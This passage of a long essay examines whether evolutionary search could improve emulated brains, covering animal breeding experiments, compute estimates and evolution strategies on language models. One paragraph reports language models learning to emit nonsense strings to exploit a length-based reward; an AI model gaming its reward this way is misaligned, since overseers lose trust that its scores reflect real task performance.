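Rafal Smigrodzki replied that brains are modular and organise themselves from a fairly small set of principles. As evidence, Smigrodzki cited brain–machine interfaces, in which a few hundred electrodes and some software can move a limb while bypassing the cerebellum and spinal cord. Hanson answered that this one fact doesn't make the brain more modular than most software, and that nobody knows whether the principles are few.

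In a separate essay, *How Good 99% Brains?*, Hanson warns against measuring progress by the volume of brain that scientists understand. A large region may repeat something simple many times, as a large part of a computer's memory might. Scientists could therefore understand the easiest quarter of the brain's volume but only 1% or less of its equivalent of lines of code.

These arguments are mainly about understanding, which evolutionary search isn't supposed to require. They count against the search only if random changes to a brain nearly always make it worse. Alex Mennen, whose version of the proposal opened the discussion above, took Hanson to be claiming this and replied that brains are surprisingly resilient. Many people function with damaged or deformed brains, some with a whole hemisphere removed. Electrical stimulation can also improve performance at certain narrow tasks.

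Mennen and Hanson disagree less than this suggests. Mennen accepts that the average random change to a brain is harmful and expects a search to produce large numbers of psychologically broken copies. When Mennen asked him, Hanson wasn't very confident that evolutionary algorithms would fail to make ems significantly more intelligent. He was more confident that the improvement wouldn't transform em society. So the dispute is about how good the best few changes out of many would be.

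The hemisphere cases show that a brain can lose an enormous amount of tissue and still score well above zero on fitness. Its fitness landscape is therefore unlike that of the lock in the first section, where every wrong setting scored the same. But these cases are only evidence about surviving damage. We can't infer from them that chance changes would improve a brain, just as we can't infer from a bridge staying up after losing a girder that removing or bending girders at random will eventually make it stronger.

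Recovery also takes time. People who have a hemisphere removed are usually children with severe epilepsy, and their remaining hemisphere takes over many of the lost functions as they grow. An emulated variant would need a similar period to readjust before a tester could judge it fairly, so every test would take longer.

Resilience might help a search indirectly. Hanson himself has argued that evolved systems improve more easily when they have spare parts. In his toy problem, a circuit of logic gates connects four inputs to four outputs. Four gates are enough to produce any behaviour the circuit could have, but random search works badly with so few because almost every change breaks something. It works well with sixteen gates, because the circuit can change internally while still doing its job, until a useful new behaviour is one change away. If people can manage with half a brain, brains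 presumably have spare parts too.

The stimulation studies support Mennen's view better than the hemisphere evidence does, since they at least show an improvement. However, experimenters chose where and how to stimulate, and the gains were narrow, so the studies are examples of Hanson's limited tweaks.

### When the best of a thousand beats the original

A simple example shows how a search could succeed even though the average change does harm. Suppose the original brain has an ability of 0 on some scale, and a mutation shifts a variant's true ability by an amount drawn from a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of −3 and a standard deviation of 2. The tester sees only a test score, which is the variant's true ability plus random error with a standard deviation of 2.

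The scores then have a mean of −3 and a spread of √(2² + 2²) ≈ 2.83. Among 1,000 variants, the highest score is typically about 3.24 standard deviations above the mean:

−3 + 3.24 × 2.83 ≈ +6.2

Some of that is luck. True ability and test error contribute equally to the variation in scores, so on average only half of the winner's lead over the mean is real. The lead is about 9.2 points, and half of it is 4.6. The winner's true ability is therefore about

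−3 + 4.6 = +1.6

A tester who keeps this variant and discards the other 999 gains 1.6 points, even though about 93% of the variants were worse than the original.

If the average mutation does more harm, with a mean of −10 and everything else the same, the winning variant's true ability is −10 + 4.6 = −5.4, much worse than the original. A sensible tester would also include an unaltered copy in the test, which would usually outscore the winning variant, so the search would stall instead of going backwards. Only about one variant in 3.5 million would be a real improvement, and the tester would need nearly a trillion variants for the top scorer to be, on average, as good as the original.

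Hanson and Mennen can agree that most changes are bad and still reach opposite conclusions, depending on how large the average harm is compared with the spread. Resilience affects both, because a brain that compensates well for damage tends to reduce the harm of a bad change but may also cancel the benefit of a good one. If resilience halved both numbers in the original example, the mean would be −1.5 and the spread 1. With the same test, the expected gain would fall from 1.6 to about zero, because the test's error would hide more of the differences between variants.

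Making fewer changes to each variant also reduces the harm, but it can produce an improvement only if the test is precise enough to detect small gains. Suppose each variant in the bad case has 100 independent changes whose effects add up. The average harm grows in proportion to the number of changes, but the spread grows only with the square root of that number. With nine changes instead of 100, the mean is −0.9 and the spread is 0.6. Among 1,000 variants, a perfectly accurate test would then find one about 1 point better than the original, but the test with an error of 2 would still pick one about 0.3 points worse.

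All of this assumes that the effects of mutations follow a normal curve, whose upper tail guarantees that improvements exist and that a tester who makes enough variants will find them. Nobody has measured the shape of that tail for a brain, and it may contain no improvements. Suppose half of all mutations lower the score by 1 point and the other half lower it by 5. The mean is again −3 and the spread is again 2, but no variant is better than the original, however many are made. The curve may also change from round to round. Easy improvements tend to be found first, so if the first round gains 1.6 points, ten rounds may not gain 16.

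### Breeding guppies for larger brains

Breeders have run something like this search on living animals, using the genome as the encoding. In *Artificial Selection on Relative Brain Size in the Guppy*, Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues (2013) selected guppies for large or small brains relative to their bodies. A living guppy's brain can't be weighed, so the team let each pair breed before killing and dissecting them. *Positive genetic correlation between brain size and sexual traits in male guppies* describes the selection procedure. The team began with three populations of 75 pairs. They compared each parent's brain weight with the weight predicted from its body length, added the two parents' differences together, and bred the next generation from the offspring of the top and bottom quarters of pairs. In later generations they used the offspring of the 30 most extreme pairs in each direction.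 This produced three large-brained lines and three small-brained lines.

After two generations the lines differed by 9% in relative brain size. To test whether the larger brains were any better, the team placed cards with two or four symbols at the ends of a female's tank and put food only beside one of the numbers. Later they showed the cards without food and noted which way she swam first. The large-brained females chose correctly more often.

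The biologists Susan Healy and Candy Rowe doubted that this was a difference in learning. They suggested that the large-brained fish might have eaten more during training or had a built-in preference for one of the numbers. Kotrschal and colleagues replied in *The benefit of evolving a larger brain* (2013) that the fish had no other food and all of them ate daily. Untrained fish from the same lines also showed no significant difference in which card they preferred. In *A larger brain confers a benefit* (2014), the group found that large-brained males learned their way through a maze to a female faster. The result is fairly convincing because it held across two tasks, two rewards and both sexes.

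However, it has limits that matter for a search. Boussard, Buechel and colleagues (2020), in *Brain size does not predict learning strategies*, gave 96 females from these lines a harder test. By the fifth generation, the lines differed by 15.4% in relative brain size and 11.9% in number of neurons. Each fish learned that food lay under a red disc and not a yellow one, or the other way round. The experimenters then reversed the rule ten times, with 30 trials after each reversal. An animal that works out that the rule keeps switching can adapt faster each time.

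The large-brained fish relearned somewhat faster within each reversal but made more errors on the first trial after a switch, apparently because they remembered the old rule better. Both groups got worse at switching as the reversals went on. More neurons had improved learning and memory without producing the more general skill of learning how to learn, which is closer to the goal of a search for general intelligence.

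All these tests compare fish bred for large brains with fish bred for small ones, so some of the difference may come from making the small-brained fish worse. The large-brained fish's advantage over unselected guppies is more relevant to improving an ordinary brain, and it is probably smaller.

The larger brains had drawbacks. Large-brained fish had smaller guts and fewer offspring, and Kotrschal (2015) found that the females grew more slowly for their first ten weeks. In National Geographic's *Scientists Breed Smarter Fish But Reveal the Costs of Big Brains*, the anthropologist Leslie Aiello was wary of extending the conclusion beyond guppies and wanted the experiment repeated in mammals such as mice.

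Those particular drawbacks may not matter for an emulation. A simulated guppy needs no gut, and the person running the search decides how many copies it has. If natural selection kept brains small partly to save food, it may have rejected changes that would improve a brain, for reasons that don't apply to software. Extra neurons would require more computing instead, and some side effects would remain. Kotrschal, Lievens and colleagues (2014), in *Artificial Selection on Relative Brain Size Reveals a Positive Genetic Correlation*, found that selection for brain size had also changed the fishes' personalities.

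### Tryon's rats

Psychologists at Berkeley had earlier selected directly for ability, rather than selecting for size and then looking for ability as the guppy breeders did. According to *Tolman and Tryon* (Innis, 1992), Edward Tolman was the first to publish such an attempt. In *Inheritance of Maze-Learning Ability in Rats* (1924), he ran 82 rats through a maze repeatedly and found that a rat's errors on one trial barely predicted its errors on another. In the worked example's terms, nearly all the variation in scores was test error, so choosing the best scorers was close to choosing at random.

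His student Robert Tryon built a better test, a maze with 17 T-shaped junctions and machinery that ran the rats through it automatically. Each rat made nineteen trials, by the end of which practice had stopped improving its score (Tryon, 1939). Tryon bred the rats that made the fewest errors with each other, and did the same with those that made the most. *Tryon's Rat Experiment*, an online review of the work, reports that the "maze-bright" and "maze-dull" lines had separated almost completely after seven generations.

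In 1963, Robert Rosenthal and Kermit Fode gave students ordinary rats labelled bright or dull. The supposedly bright rats did slightly better, which suggested that Tryon's result might also reflect what the experimenters expected. The online review rejects this explanation, and seems right to, because the effect of the labels was tiny compared with the difference between Tryon's lines, and no human handled his rats during testing.

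The separation was real, but the bright rats weren't generally more intelligent. The same review concludes that the gain was specific to running mazes, and it may have been narrower still. Duvelle and Grieves (2026), in *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on*, think rats could solve Tryon's maze by memorising a sequence of left and right turns, or by following the scent of earlier rats. Neither method requires understanding the maze's layout. In 1946, Tolman and two colleagues trained rats from both lines to reach food by a roundabout path, then blocked the path and offered 18 new ones. Of the 53 rats that made a choice, 19 took the path leading straight to where the food had been, about half of them bright and half dull. The bright rats therefore showed no advantage on this test, though it's a shaky measure of intelligence because later experiments have mostly failed to find rats taking the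 shortcut at all.

Other researchers found that the lines differed in motivation, and a rat that cares more about food will make fewer errors without being any cleverer. Tryon (1942) had warned against calling a score in one maze "maze ability", as if it measured a capacity to learn all mazes. He recommended defining what an experiment measures as behaviour in a particular situation. The breeding improved performance in the maze used, and a search through emulated brains would likewise improve performance on whatever test it used.

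Such projects could run for many generations. Heron (1941), in *The Inheritance of Brightness and Dullness in Maze Learning Ability*, reported on a similar one at Minnesota that had reached its sixteenth. Wahlsten (1972), reviewing genetic experiments on animal learning, thought that the measures of learning had not advanced as the genetics had. A long search through emulated brains would need harder tests as the candidates improved, because once most of them score near the top, there is little difference between them to select on.

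### Where the useful variation came from

Neither the fish nor the rats are a fair test of random mutation. A genetic study of the guppies, *Expression change in Angiopoietin-1 underlies change in relative brain size in fish*, notes that all three populations responded within a few generations. That is too fast for new mutations to explain, so the breeders must have been sorting and recombining gene variants that the fish already had. Natural selection had acted on those variants for a long time and had removed most of the disastrous ones. In the terms of the worked example, the average harm was close to zero before the breeding began. Seven generations of rats would also have been too few for new mutations to have much effect.

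A single emulated mouse has no such stock of variants, and mutating its synapses at random would be a much less promising search than Tryon's. The closest equivalent to what the breeders did would be to combine many mice. Genomes are straightforward to combine because two mice have matching genes and a child can take some from each. Wiring diagrams are harder, since the neurons of one mouse brain don't correspond one to one with those of another, and nobody can say which synapse in the first should replace which in the second. A workable compromise is to combine cell-type parameters. Two mice have largely the same types of cell, so a variant could take its ion-channel densities from one mouse and its learning rates from another without simulating growth.

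Combining existing mice can only rearrange differences that mice already have. Breeders can push a trait well beyond the range of the original population this way, but a search aimed at human-level intelligence would eventually need changes that no mouse has ever had. Those would have to come from new mutations, which do more harm on average than existing differences.

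## What the search would select for and how much computing it would need

A search improves whatever its test measures, as Tryon's rats showed, so a fitness function for general intelligence has to be broad and hard to game. It also has to be quick, because the search will run it on every variant.

### Scoring a mind

An emulated mouse might have to find food in an unfamiliar maze, learn which of two smells predicts a reward, adjust when the rule reverses, and work out how to open a latch it has never seen. If the tester adds up the results, a large gain in one skill can offset losses in the others. Scoring each variant by its weakest result avoids this, but the result of a single test is noisier than a total.

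Gaming is harder to prevent. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) rewarded language models for giving answers about as long as the shortest correct one. Under a common training method, some models learned to produce short strings of nonsense symbols, which scored well because the reward depended only on length. An emulated mouse could likewise do well in mazes because it was hungry or tended to turn left. Changing the mazes every round would remove the advantage of turning left, but hunger would still help.

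Mennen expected evolutionary search on emulations to be very slow in subjective time (time as the emulation experiences it), unless someone finds a much faster way to judge a mind than letting it attempt difficult tasks. An emulated mouse that needs twenty trials to learn a maze has to do them one after another, and the tester can't choose the next parents until the trials are over. A data centre can run a thousand copies side by side, but this doesn't shorten the trials for each mouse. Making the copies adds little time. If each of the mouse's 260 billion synapses takes four bytes, the file is about a terabyte, which a data centre can copy in minutes.

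A search of 1,000 rounds, each testing mouse emulations for a simulated year, would take 1,000 simulated years. Emulations running 1,000 times faster than real time would finish it in one calendar year. Present simulations are far slower. The Fudan simulation with 86 billion neurons ran at least 65 times slower than real time, and at that rate a 20-year human childhood would take at least 1,300 years.

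How long each test lasts depends on what the search alters. If it alters ion-channel densities, the tester can change them in a copy of an adult, let the copy settle, and test it for a day. This needs little computing but may underrate the variant, because its memories formed under the old settings. A faster learning rate, for example, might overwrite those memories and look harmful in an adult, even if an animal that had it from birth would grow up cleverer. If the search alters the genome, every test has to include growing up, which takes about two months for a mouse and twenty years for a person.

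A shorter test measures each variant less accurately, even when the variant needs no time to settle. In the earlier worked example, picking the best of 1,000 variants gained about 1.6 points. With four times as much computing, the tester could test 4,000 variants, which would raise the expected gain to about 2.1 points. Testing the original 1,000 for four times as long would instead halve the error, if mistakes average out in the usual way, and raise the expected gain to about 2.8 points.

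### The cost of repeating evolution

Shulman and Bostrom (*How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, 2012) estimated how much computing it would take to repeat the evolution of intelligence from the first nervous systems onwards. They counted neurons instead of animals because scoring candidates is the part of an evolutionary algorithm that usually needs the most computing, and scoring a brain means running it. About 10¹⁹ insects are alive at any time. Giving each one a fruit fly's 10⁵ neurons makes 10²⁴ neurons, which they multiplied by ten to cover all other animals. They then imagined running these 10²⁵ neurons through a billion years of evolution in one year.

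The computing needed per neuron depends on the model. A very simple model needs about 1,000 arithmetic operations per simulated second. A Hodgkin–Huxley model, which tracks the currents through a neuron's ion channels, needs 1.2 million. Dividing the neuron into many compartments multiplies that by 1,000 to 10,000, while models that treat groups of neurons as units could need 100 to 1,000 times fewer operations than the simple one. Shulman and Bostrom used these figures to derive a range of 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ operations per second, sustained for a year.

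The upper end is right:

10²⁵ neurons × 10⁹ (a billion years in one) × 1.2 × 10¹⁰ ≈ 10⁴⁴

The lower end isn't. The cheapest model they describe costs one operation per neuron per second, which gives

10²⁵ × 10⁹ × 1 = 10³⁴

The total would be 10³¹ only if simulating a neuron took one operation every 17 minutes. Perhaps the 1,000-fold saving was counted twice. The error makes little difference to the conclusion, since even 10³¹ was a million billion times the speed of the best supercomputer in 2012.

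Over a year, the corrected range is 3 × 10⁴¹ to 4 × 10⁵¹ operations. Ajeya Cotra estimated in a 2020 draft report on forecasting AI that evolution performed about 10⁴¹ operations, close to the lower end of that range.

Shulman and Bostrom thought a directed search could need far less computing, because natural selection is a wasteful way to look for intelligence. Much of it acts on other traits, such as immune defences against parasites. It often selects against intelligence, which uses energy, delays maturity, and brings little benefit to an animal likely to die young. Evolution also keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal. An engineer could avoid all this, set tests that get harder in small steps, and notice when the search was stuck. The tests could also be abstract puzzles, which take much less computing than simulating a lifetime in a realistic world. Shulman and Bostrom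 couldn't say how much computing these changes would save, but mentioned 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) as possibilities. Their estimate also assumes that evolution didn't need extraordinary luck to produce intelligence, which they treated as a separate question.

In the comments on *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano suggested that an hour in a carefully designed environment might reveal as much about a person's fitness as a whole life does in natural evolution. That would reduce the computing needed by about five orders of magnitude. Better mutation rates and better use of past scores might reduce it by a few more. Christiano gave more than a 1% chance that a clean theory of evolution would have made the project tractable in 2014.

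Another commenter objected that the published estimate covers only the neurons and leaves out the test itself, and that nobody knows which series of problems would favour general intelligence over a collection of specialised tricks. This is a good objection. Christiano's hour-long test would vastly reduce the computing needed, but nobody has such a test.

### The cost of starting from an emulation

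A search that begins with an emulated animal can skip most of that history. The main costs are then the size of the brain, the length of each test and the number of variants. With Hodgkin–Huxley neurons, one year of a mouse's life takes

7 × 10⁷ neurons × 1.2 × 10⁶ operations per second × 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds ≈ 2.7 × 10²¹ operations

A million such variants, which could mean 1,000 rounds of 1,000, would take 2.7 × 10²⁷. For a person raised for 20 years, the figure is

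8.6 × 10¹⁰ × 1.2 × 10⁶ × 6.3 × 10⁸ ≈ 6.5 × 10²⁵ operations

and a million variants would take 6.5 × 10³¹. They would also be a million childhoods, many of them badly damaged, which is a moral problem before it is a financial one.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, lists Grok 4 (2025) as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Developers often keep their figures secret, as the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) points out, so there may well have been larger runs in 2026. Epoch AI also finds that the computing used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year. One more year of that growth after Grok 4 would give 2.5 × 10²⁷ operations for a leading model in 2026. The mouse search would need roughly that much, about five times as much computing as Grok 4.

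A single data centre could run the mouse search. According to *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025), the largest data centre in late 2025 could repeat the training of GPT-4 more than 20 times a month, and one Microsoft site should manage over 225 a month by the end of 2027. Training GPT-4 took roughly 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so the mouse search is equivalent to about 130 such runs. It would take the 2025 site around six months and the 2027 site less than three weeks.

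The human search would need 130,000 times the computing of Grok 4. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) puts the world's stock of AI chips in January 2026 at the equivalent of 15 million Nvidia H100s. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second, so the whole stock would need about 140 years to run the search. By August, about 20 million AI chips were in use, with 200 million expected by the end of 2028, according to *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence* by Satariano, Mozur and colleagues. If those chips were as fast as an H100 on average, all 200 million would need a decade to run the search.

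Changing the assumptions moves these totals a long way:

| Assumptions | A million mice | A million people |
|---|---|---|
| As above: one year per mouse, 20 years per person | 2.7 × 10²⁷ | 6.5 × 10³¹ |
| One-day test of an altered adult | 7 × 10²⁴ | 9 × 10²⁷ |
| Full length, with simple neurons at 1,000 operations per second | 2 × 10²⁴ | 5 × 10²⁸ |
| Full length, with neurons 1,000 times more detailed, or a billion variants | 2.7 × 10³⁰ | 6.5 × 10³⁴ |

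The neuron model in the first row implies about 10¹⁷ operations per second for a human brain. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, has published a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ for matching what the brain can do, so this figure is at the top. Using the bottom of the range would reduce the computing needed for the human search by a factor of 10,000, but it would leave only about 100 operations per second for each neuron. That might be enough to match the brain's abilities, but it is less likely to be enough to emulate it.

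All the figures in the table are probably too low. They leave out the simulated body and its surroundings, and they are based on chips running at full speed, which is unusual when a program has to keep fetching synapse data from memory. Learning also adds computation. A mouse neuron has about 3,700 synapses, so if a learning rule needed ten operations per synapse every millisecond, updating the synapses would take about 30 times as much computation as simulating the Hodgkin–Huxley neuron they belong to.

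The number of variants is the weakest assumption. A million is a round number chosen for convenience, and there is no biological reason to think it would be enough to get from a mouse to human-level intelligence. The million-mouse search uses about 40 trillion times less computing than Cotra's estimate for evolution. Starting from a mouse brain and directing the search better than evolution did would have to make up the whole difference.

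### Why gradients usually win

Nearly all large neural networks learn by gradient descent, which is far more efficient than blind variation when it works. Suppose someone wants to know which way to move each of a network's 1,000 parameters (adjustable numbers). They could use trial and error, nudging one parameter at a time and running the network 1,000 times. Backpropagation, the usual way of calculating gradients, works backwards through the recorded steps of a single run to find the effect of every parameter, which takes about as much computation as two more runs.

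A random variant changes every parameter at once and receives a single score, which doesn't show which changes helped. In a network with d parameters, typically only about 1/√d of a random change lies along the best direction. With seven billion parameters, that is one part in 84,000. *Hyper-ES* (2026) describes such variants as nearly at right angles to the best direction, and adds that population size grows far more slowly than the number of parameters, so larger populations don't solve the problem. Christiano thought that using gradients could reduce the computing needed by a factor as large as the number of parameters, which for a repeat of evolution might be ten orders of magnitude.

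Gradient-based training needs a score that changes smoothly and a record of every step that led to it. A spiking neuron either fires or doesn't, so a small change in its input usually has no effect and occasionally has a large one. Engineers can approximate gradients despite this, but the length of an animal's life is a bigger obstacle. A year contains about 3 × 10¹⁰ milliseconds, and backpropagation would have to store or recompute the state of the whole brain at each of them. An evolutionary algorithm needs only the final score. *Gradient-Free Training of Spiking Neural Networks via Low-Rank Evolution Strategies* (2026) already uses this approach to train artificial spiking networks, though not emulations.

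### Evolution strategies on language models

Since 2025, several groups have applied an evolutionary method to language models with billions of parameters. The method, called evolution strategies, differs from the search described so far because it doesn't keep the best variant. It moves the parent a little way towards the variants that scored well and away from those that scored badly:

new parent = old parent + (α/N) × (Z₁ε₁ + Z₂ε₂ + … + Z_Nε_N)

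Each ε is the random change that made one variant, and Z is how far that variant's score lay above or below the average, in standard deviations. N is the number of variants, and α sets the step size.

Qiu and colleagues used evolution strategies on seven models with between 0.5 and 8 billion parameters. They needed only 30 variants per round, while earlier work had used 10,000 or more on much smaller networks. The task was Countdown, which requires combining given numbers to reach a target, such as making 24 from 3, 5 and 9. They compared evolution strategies with GRPO, a standard form of reinforcement learning in which a model answers each question several times and gradients make its better answers more likely. Evolution strategies raised accuracy by 36.4 percentage points on average, against about 21 for GRPO. They raised the accuracy of one model with three billion parameters from 10.0%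 to 60.5%, while GRPO raised it to 32.5% at best. In the experiment on short answers, evolution strategies never produced the nonsense symbols.

The size of evolution strategies' advantage is doubtful. Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, compared evolution strategies with GRPO on two models and four tasks, and GRPO scored higher in seven of the eight comparisons. Most of the gaps were small, but on Countdown one model reached 37.6% with GRPO and only 15.2% with evolution strategies. With the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on Countdown, GRPO reached 14.8% in tests by Qiu and colleagues and 56.4% in tests by Abdi and colleagues, so much of the original advantage may have come from a weak GRPO baseline. Even so, it is surprising that random changes to billions of parameters come anywhere near the performance of a gradient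 method.

Evolution strategies work efficiently mainly when the model is already good. In *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model from scratch with a version that needs less computing, using up to 1,048,576 variants per round. The model predicted text slightly better than a comparable network trained by backpropagation on the same amount of data per step (3.40 against 3.58 bits per byte, where lower is better), but training took about 180 times as much chip time. With only two variants per round, the results were much worse. When they started from a trained model with 14 billion parameters, 12 hours on 32 chips raised its score on a 2025 mathematics competition from 7% to 33%.

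In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) made random changes to trained models of various sizes and measured how often a change improved performance on a task. Improvements were more common in larger models. They then replaced the repeated rounds of search with a single one, making about 5,000 random variants of a model, keeping the best 50 and taking a vote among those for each answer. This mostly matched or beat the standard methods, but it failed on a very small model and on models without prior training. In a toy experiment, they found useful variants near a network trained on many kinds of curve but not near an untrained one.

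This is encouraging for Mennen's side of the argument with Hanson, since a brain has also had long and varied training. But the variants that helped most with one task tended to do worse on others, so a search for general intelligence would have to reject many of them. Some of the gains were also superficial. On a set of school mathematics problems, 19.0 percentage points of the final score came from problems that the original model had answered correctly but in the wrong format, and 12.3 points came from problems that it had got wrong.

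### Progress from variants that are all worse

*The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues, November 2026) reports the most relevant result for emulated brains, which is that a model can keep improving during long stretches when all 30 of its variants are worse than it is. The worked example in the previous section stalled in that situation because the tester could keep only the best variant or the original.

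Averaging variants can improve on the parent even when every variant scores worse. Suppose the parent scores 0, and each variant contains one useful change, which adds or subtracts about 1 point, and many irrelevant changes that together subtract 10. The variants then score around −9 or −11. Because the irrelevant changes lower every score by nearly the same amount, the difference between −9 and −11 still shows which way the useful change should go. When the method averages 30 variants, weighted by score, the useful change keeps its full size. The irrelevant changes point in different directions and mostly cancel, so the loss they cause falls to a thirtieth, or about 0.33 points. The parent gains roughly 0.67 points.

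The same arithmetic explains why about 30 variants were enough for a model with seven billion parameters. Once the irrelevant changes do little damage, more variants bring little benefit. The model still moves about √(7 × 10⁹ / 30), or 15,000, units in irrelevant directions for each unit it moves in a useful one. When Dailey and colleagues tried smaller changes, some variants were better than the parent, but the model improved more slowly because random irregularities in the scores hid the differences between variants. It also improved more slowly when they took a small step towards the single best variant instead of averaging.

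So the proposal could still work even if nearly all, or even all, random changes to a brain are harmful, as long as the harm is similar enough across variants for the useful differences to show. Averaging requires the variants' parameters to match up, and in copies of a single emulation they do. A very coarse test would be a problem, because if every damaged variant fails, the scores are all the same and there are no differences to average. *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) finds that the coarseness of the score helps determine how many variants a search needs to make any progress.

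The choice of encoding also affects how far the search drifts in irrelevant directions. With 30 variants, a search over 260 billion synapses would move about 93,000 units in irrelevant directions for each useful one, while a search over 10,000 connection probabilities between cell types would move about 18. Language models can tolerate a lot of irrelevant change, but there is a limit. Abdi and colleagues found that a model trained on Countdown by evolution strategies lost about 10% of its performance on an older test of common sense, and kept getting worse on that test after its Countdown scores had levelled off. Its parameters had moved about 1,000 times as far as they did under GRPO. Drift on that scale in an emulated brain's synapses could erase much of what the animal had learned.

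If evolution strategies worked on an emulated mouse as they do on language models, the search would need much less computing than the million-variant estimate. The runs that Dailey and colleagues analysed took 500 rounds of 30 variants, or 15,000 tests. With a year of mouse life per test, that would take 4 × 10²⁵ operations, less than a tenth of the computing used to train Grok 4. But those runs only improved a trained model at one narrow puzzle. Gan and Isola found that the gains from random variants levelled off as they made more, and suggest that further gains may require searching farther from the trained model, where useful changes may again be rare. A search that had to turn a mouse into something with human-level intelligence would have to go very far from its starting point.

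## How far models of cells and circuits narrow the search

A search that has to go far from its starting brain needs a guide to which changes are worth testing. Detailed models of molecules, cells and circuits are an obvious candidate because they take much less computation to run than a simulation of a whole animal, and biologists can check them against living tissue.

### Building a brain from its parts

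In the Lifeboat Foundation essay, Cortese argues that it is easier to simulate one neuron accurately than a network of them, and that a modeller who reproduces the low-level parts accurately will also reproduce the mind. He takes the second claim from Sandberg and Bostrom. If it is true, modellers with accurate models of cells don't need a theory of how minds work.

Hanson gives a reason to expect this in *The Age of Em*. He argues that evolution shaped the brain to process signals reliably, so the physical variables that carry signals should be fairly isolated from everything else in the tissue. A modeller could then ignore most of the rest. He points out that artificial ears and eyes already work without copying every detail of the originals. Steven Byrnes (2023) quotes this passage in *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering* and disagrees with it.

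*Scanless Whole Brain Emulation*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, takes the idea furthest. It proposes growing a simulated brain from an embryo, without a brain scan. Modellers would start with chemical simulations, use them to predict how proteins behave, and adjust them until they matched laboratory measurements. They would then train a faster model to imitate the slow simulation. Next, they would combine many of these fast protein models to simulate an organelle (a working structure inside a cell), fit that simulation to data, and replace it with a faster model too. They would do the same for cells, and finally let simulated cells divide, move and connect as they do in a developing brain.

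The author argues that emulators will have to model much of brain development anyway. An emulation that learns has to form and prune connections, so, on this view, simulating development from the beginning might not be much harder. That seems optimistic, because an adult brain mostly adjusts a layout that development has already produced. The author also thinks that a neuron does less important computation than a cheap computer. Even so, emulating a human brain with one such computer per neuron would take 86 billion computers.

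The post's best argument is statistical. A neuron may contain thousands of copies of the same ion channel. If five numbers describe how one copy opens and closes, the same five describe all of them, so measuring any copy helps to fit the rest. A simulation with millions of components may therefore have very few independent parameters and need correspondingly little data.

The author calls the idea very speculative, admits having no expertise, and expects it to succeed only if work on superintelligence stops for a long time. The plan would be to start with roundworms and check each simulated embryo against real ones before letting it develop further. The commenter p1esk (2013), replying to Cortese's essay, had already suggested growing a brain from something like an embryo, arguing that a scan of dead tissue might only produce a dead brain.

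### How accurate parts can make an inaccurate brain

Small errors in the parts can become large errors in the whole. Suppose a group of neurons excites itself, so that each burst of activity produces another burst r times as large. One unit of input then leads to a total of

1 + r + r² + … = 1/(1 − r)

units of activity. With r = 0.95, the total is 20. If the modeller makes every synapse 2% too strong, r rises to 0.969 and the total to 32. If the synapses are 6% too strong, r exceeds 1 and the activity keeps growing until something else stops it.

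Independent errors would mostly cancel. If 10,000 equally strong synapses each had a random error of 2%, their combined input would be off by about 0.02%. Sharing parameters between synapses makes the model easy to fit, but an error in a shared parameter affects all of those synapses in the same way, so it doesn't cancel.

The scanless proposal's answer is to compare the simulation with real tissue at every level and correct it before going on. This works if somebody has measured the right thing, and Byrnes gives examples of how hard that can be. While a young animal suckles, its mother's oxytocin neurons fire together every few minutes and release a pulse of the hormone. Neither synapses nor electrical junctions link these cells. Researchers took about twenty years to explain how they synchronise, even though they knew exactly which behaviour they were trying to reproduce and the cells were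 unusually easy to study. A computer model published in 2008 reproduced the pulses by having the cells release chemicals from their dendrites, the branches that normally receive signals.

Timing causes similar trouble. An animal that feels sick a few hours after trying a new food will learn to avoid it. Byrnes describes two molecular changes, lasting about three and about eight hours, that seem to let the animal link the food to the sickness. An experimenter who assumed that a neuron's response depended only on the last few seconds would struggle to explain the data.

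Byrnes also doubts that the brain has only a few kinds of parts. The thalamus, for example, contains junctions between three neurons instead of the usual two, and one of the three sends its signal from a dendrite. The more such exceptions there are, the less a modeller saves by sharing parameters. Zanichelli and colleagues consider it unresolved which biological details a faithful emulation needs, and p1esk pointed out that a modeller who doesn't know may have to include them all.

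These examples show that building from the parts is slow, but not that it is impossible. The oxytocin model did eventually produce the pulses.

### Twenty million lobster circuits

An experiment by Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) bears directly on whether accurate models of neurons make an accurate model of a circuit. They simulated a simplified version of the pyloric circuit, a small group of neurons in the lobster's stomach nervous system that fire in a repeating sequence of three bursts. Their version had three model neurons and seven synapses.

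They took five or six versions of each neuron from a database of almost 1.7 million. Every version behaved like a real neuron of its type when cut off from the others. Each synapse could have one of five or six strengths, from nothing at all to strong enough to more or less dictate the receiving cell's voltage. They simulated every combination:

5⁶ × 6⁴ = 20,250,000 circuits

About 20% of the circuits produced three bursts in the right order. The team then applied a stricter test based on recordings from 99 lobsters. A circuit passed if 15 features of its rhythm, such as the length of each burst, were all within two standard deviations of the lobsters' average. 452,516 circuits passed, or 2.2% of all the circuits.

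The team built every circuit from realistic neurons, but about 98% of the circuits did not produce a realistic rhythm. All 150 combinations of neurons could produce one, but only with suitable synapses. Checking each cell in isolation is therefore not enough. This doesn't refute Cortese, because a modeller who also knew the true synaptic strengths would have had the right circuit.

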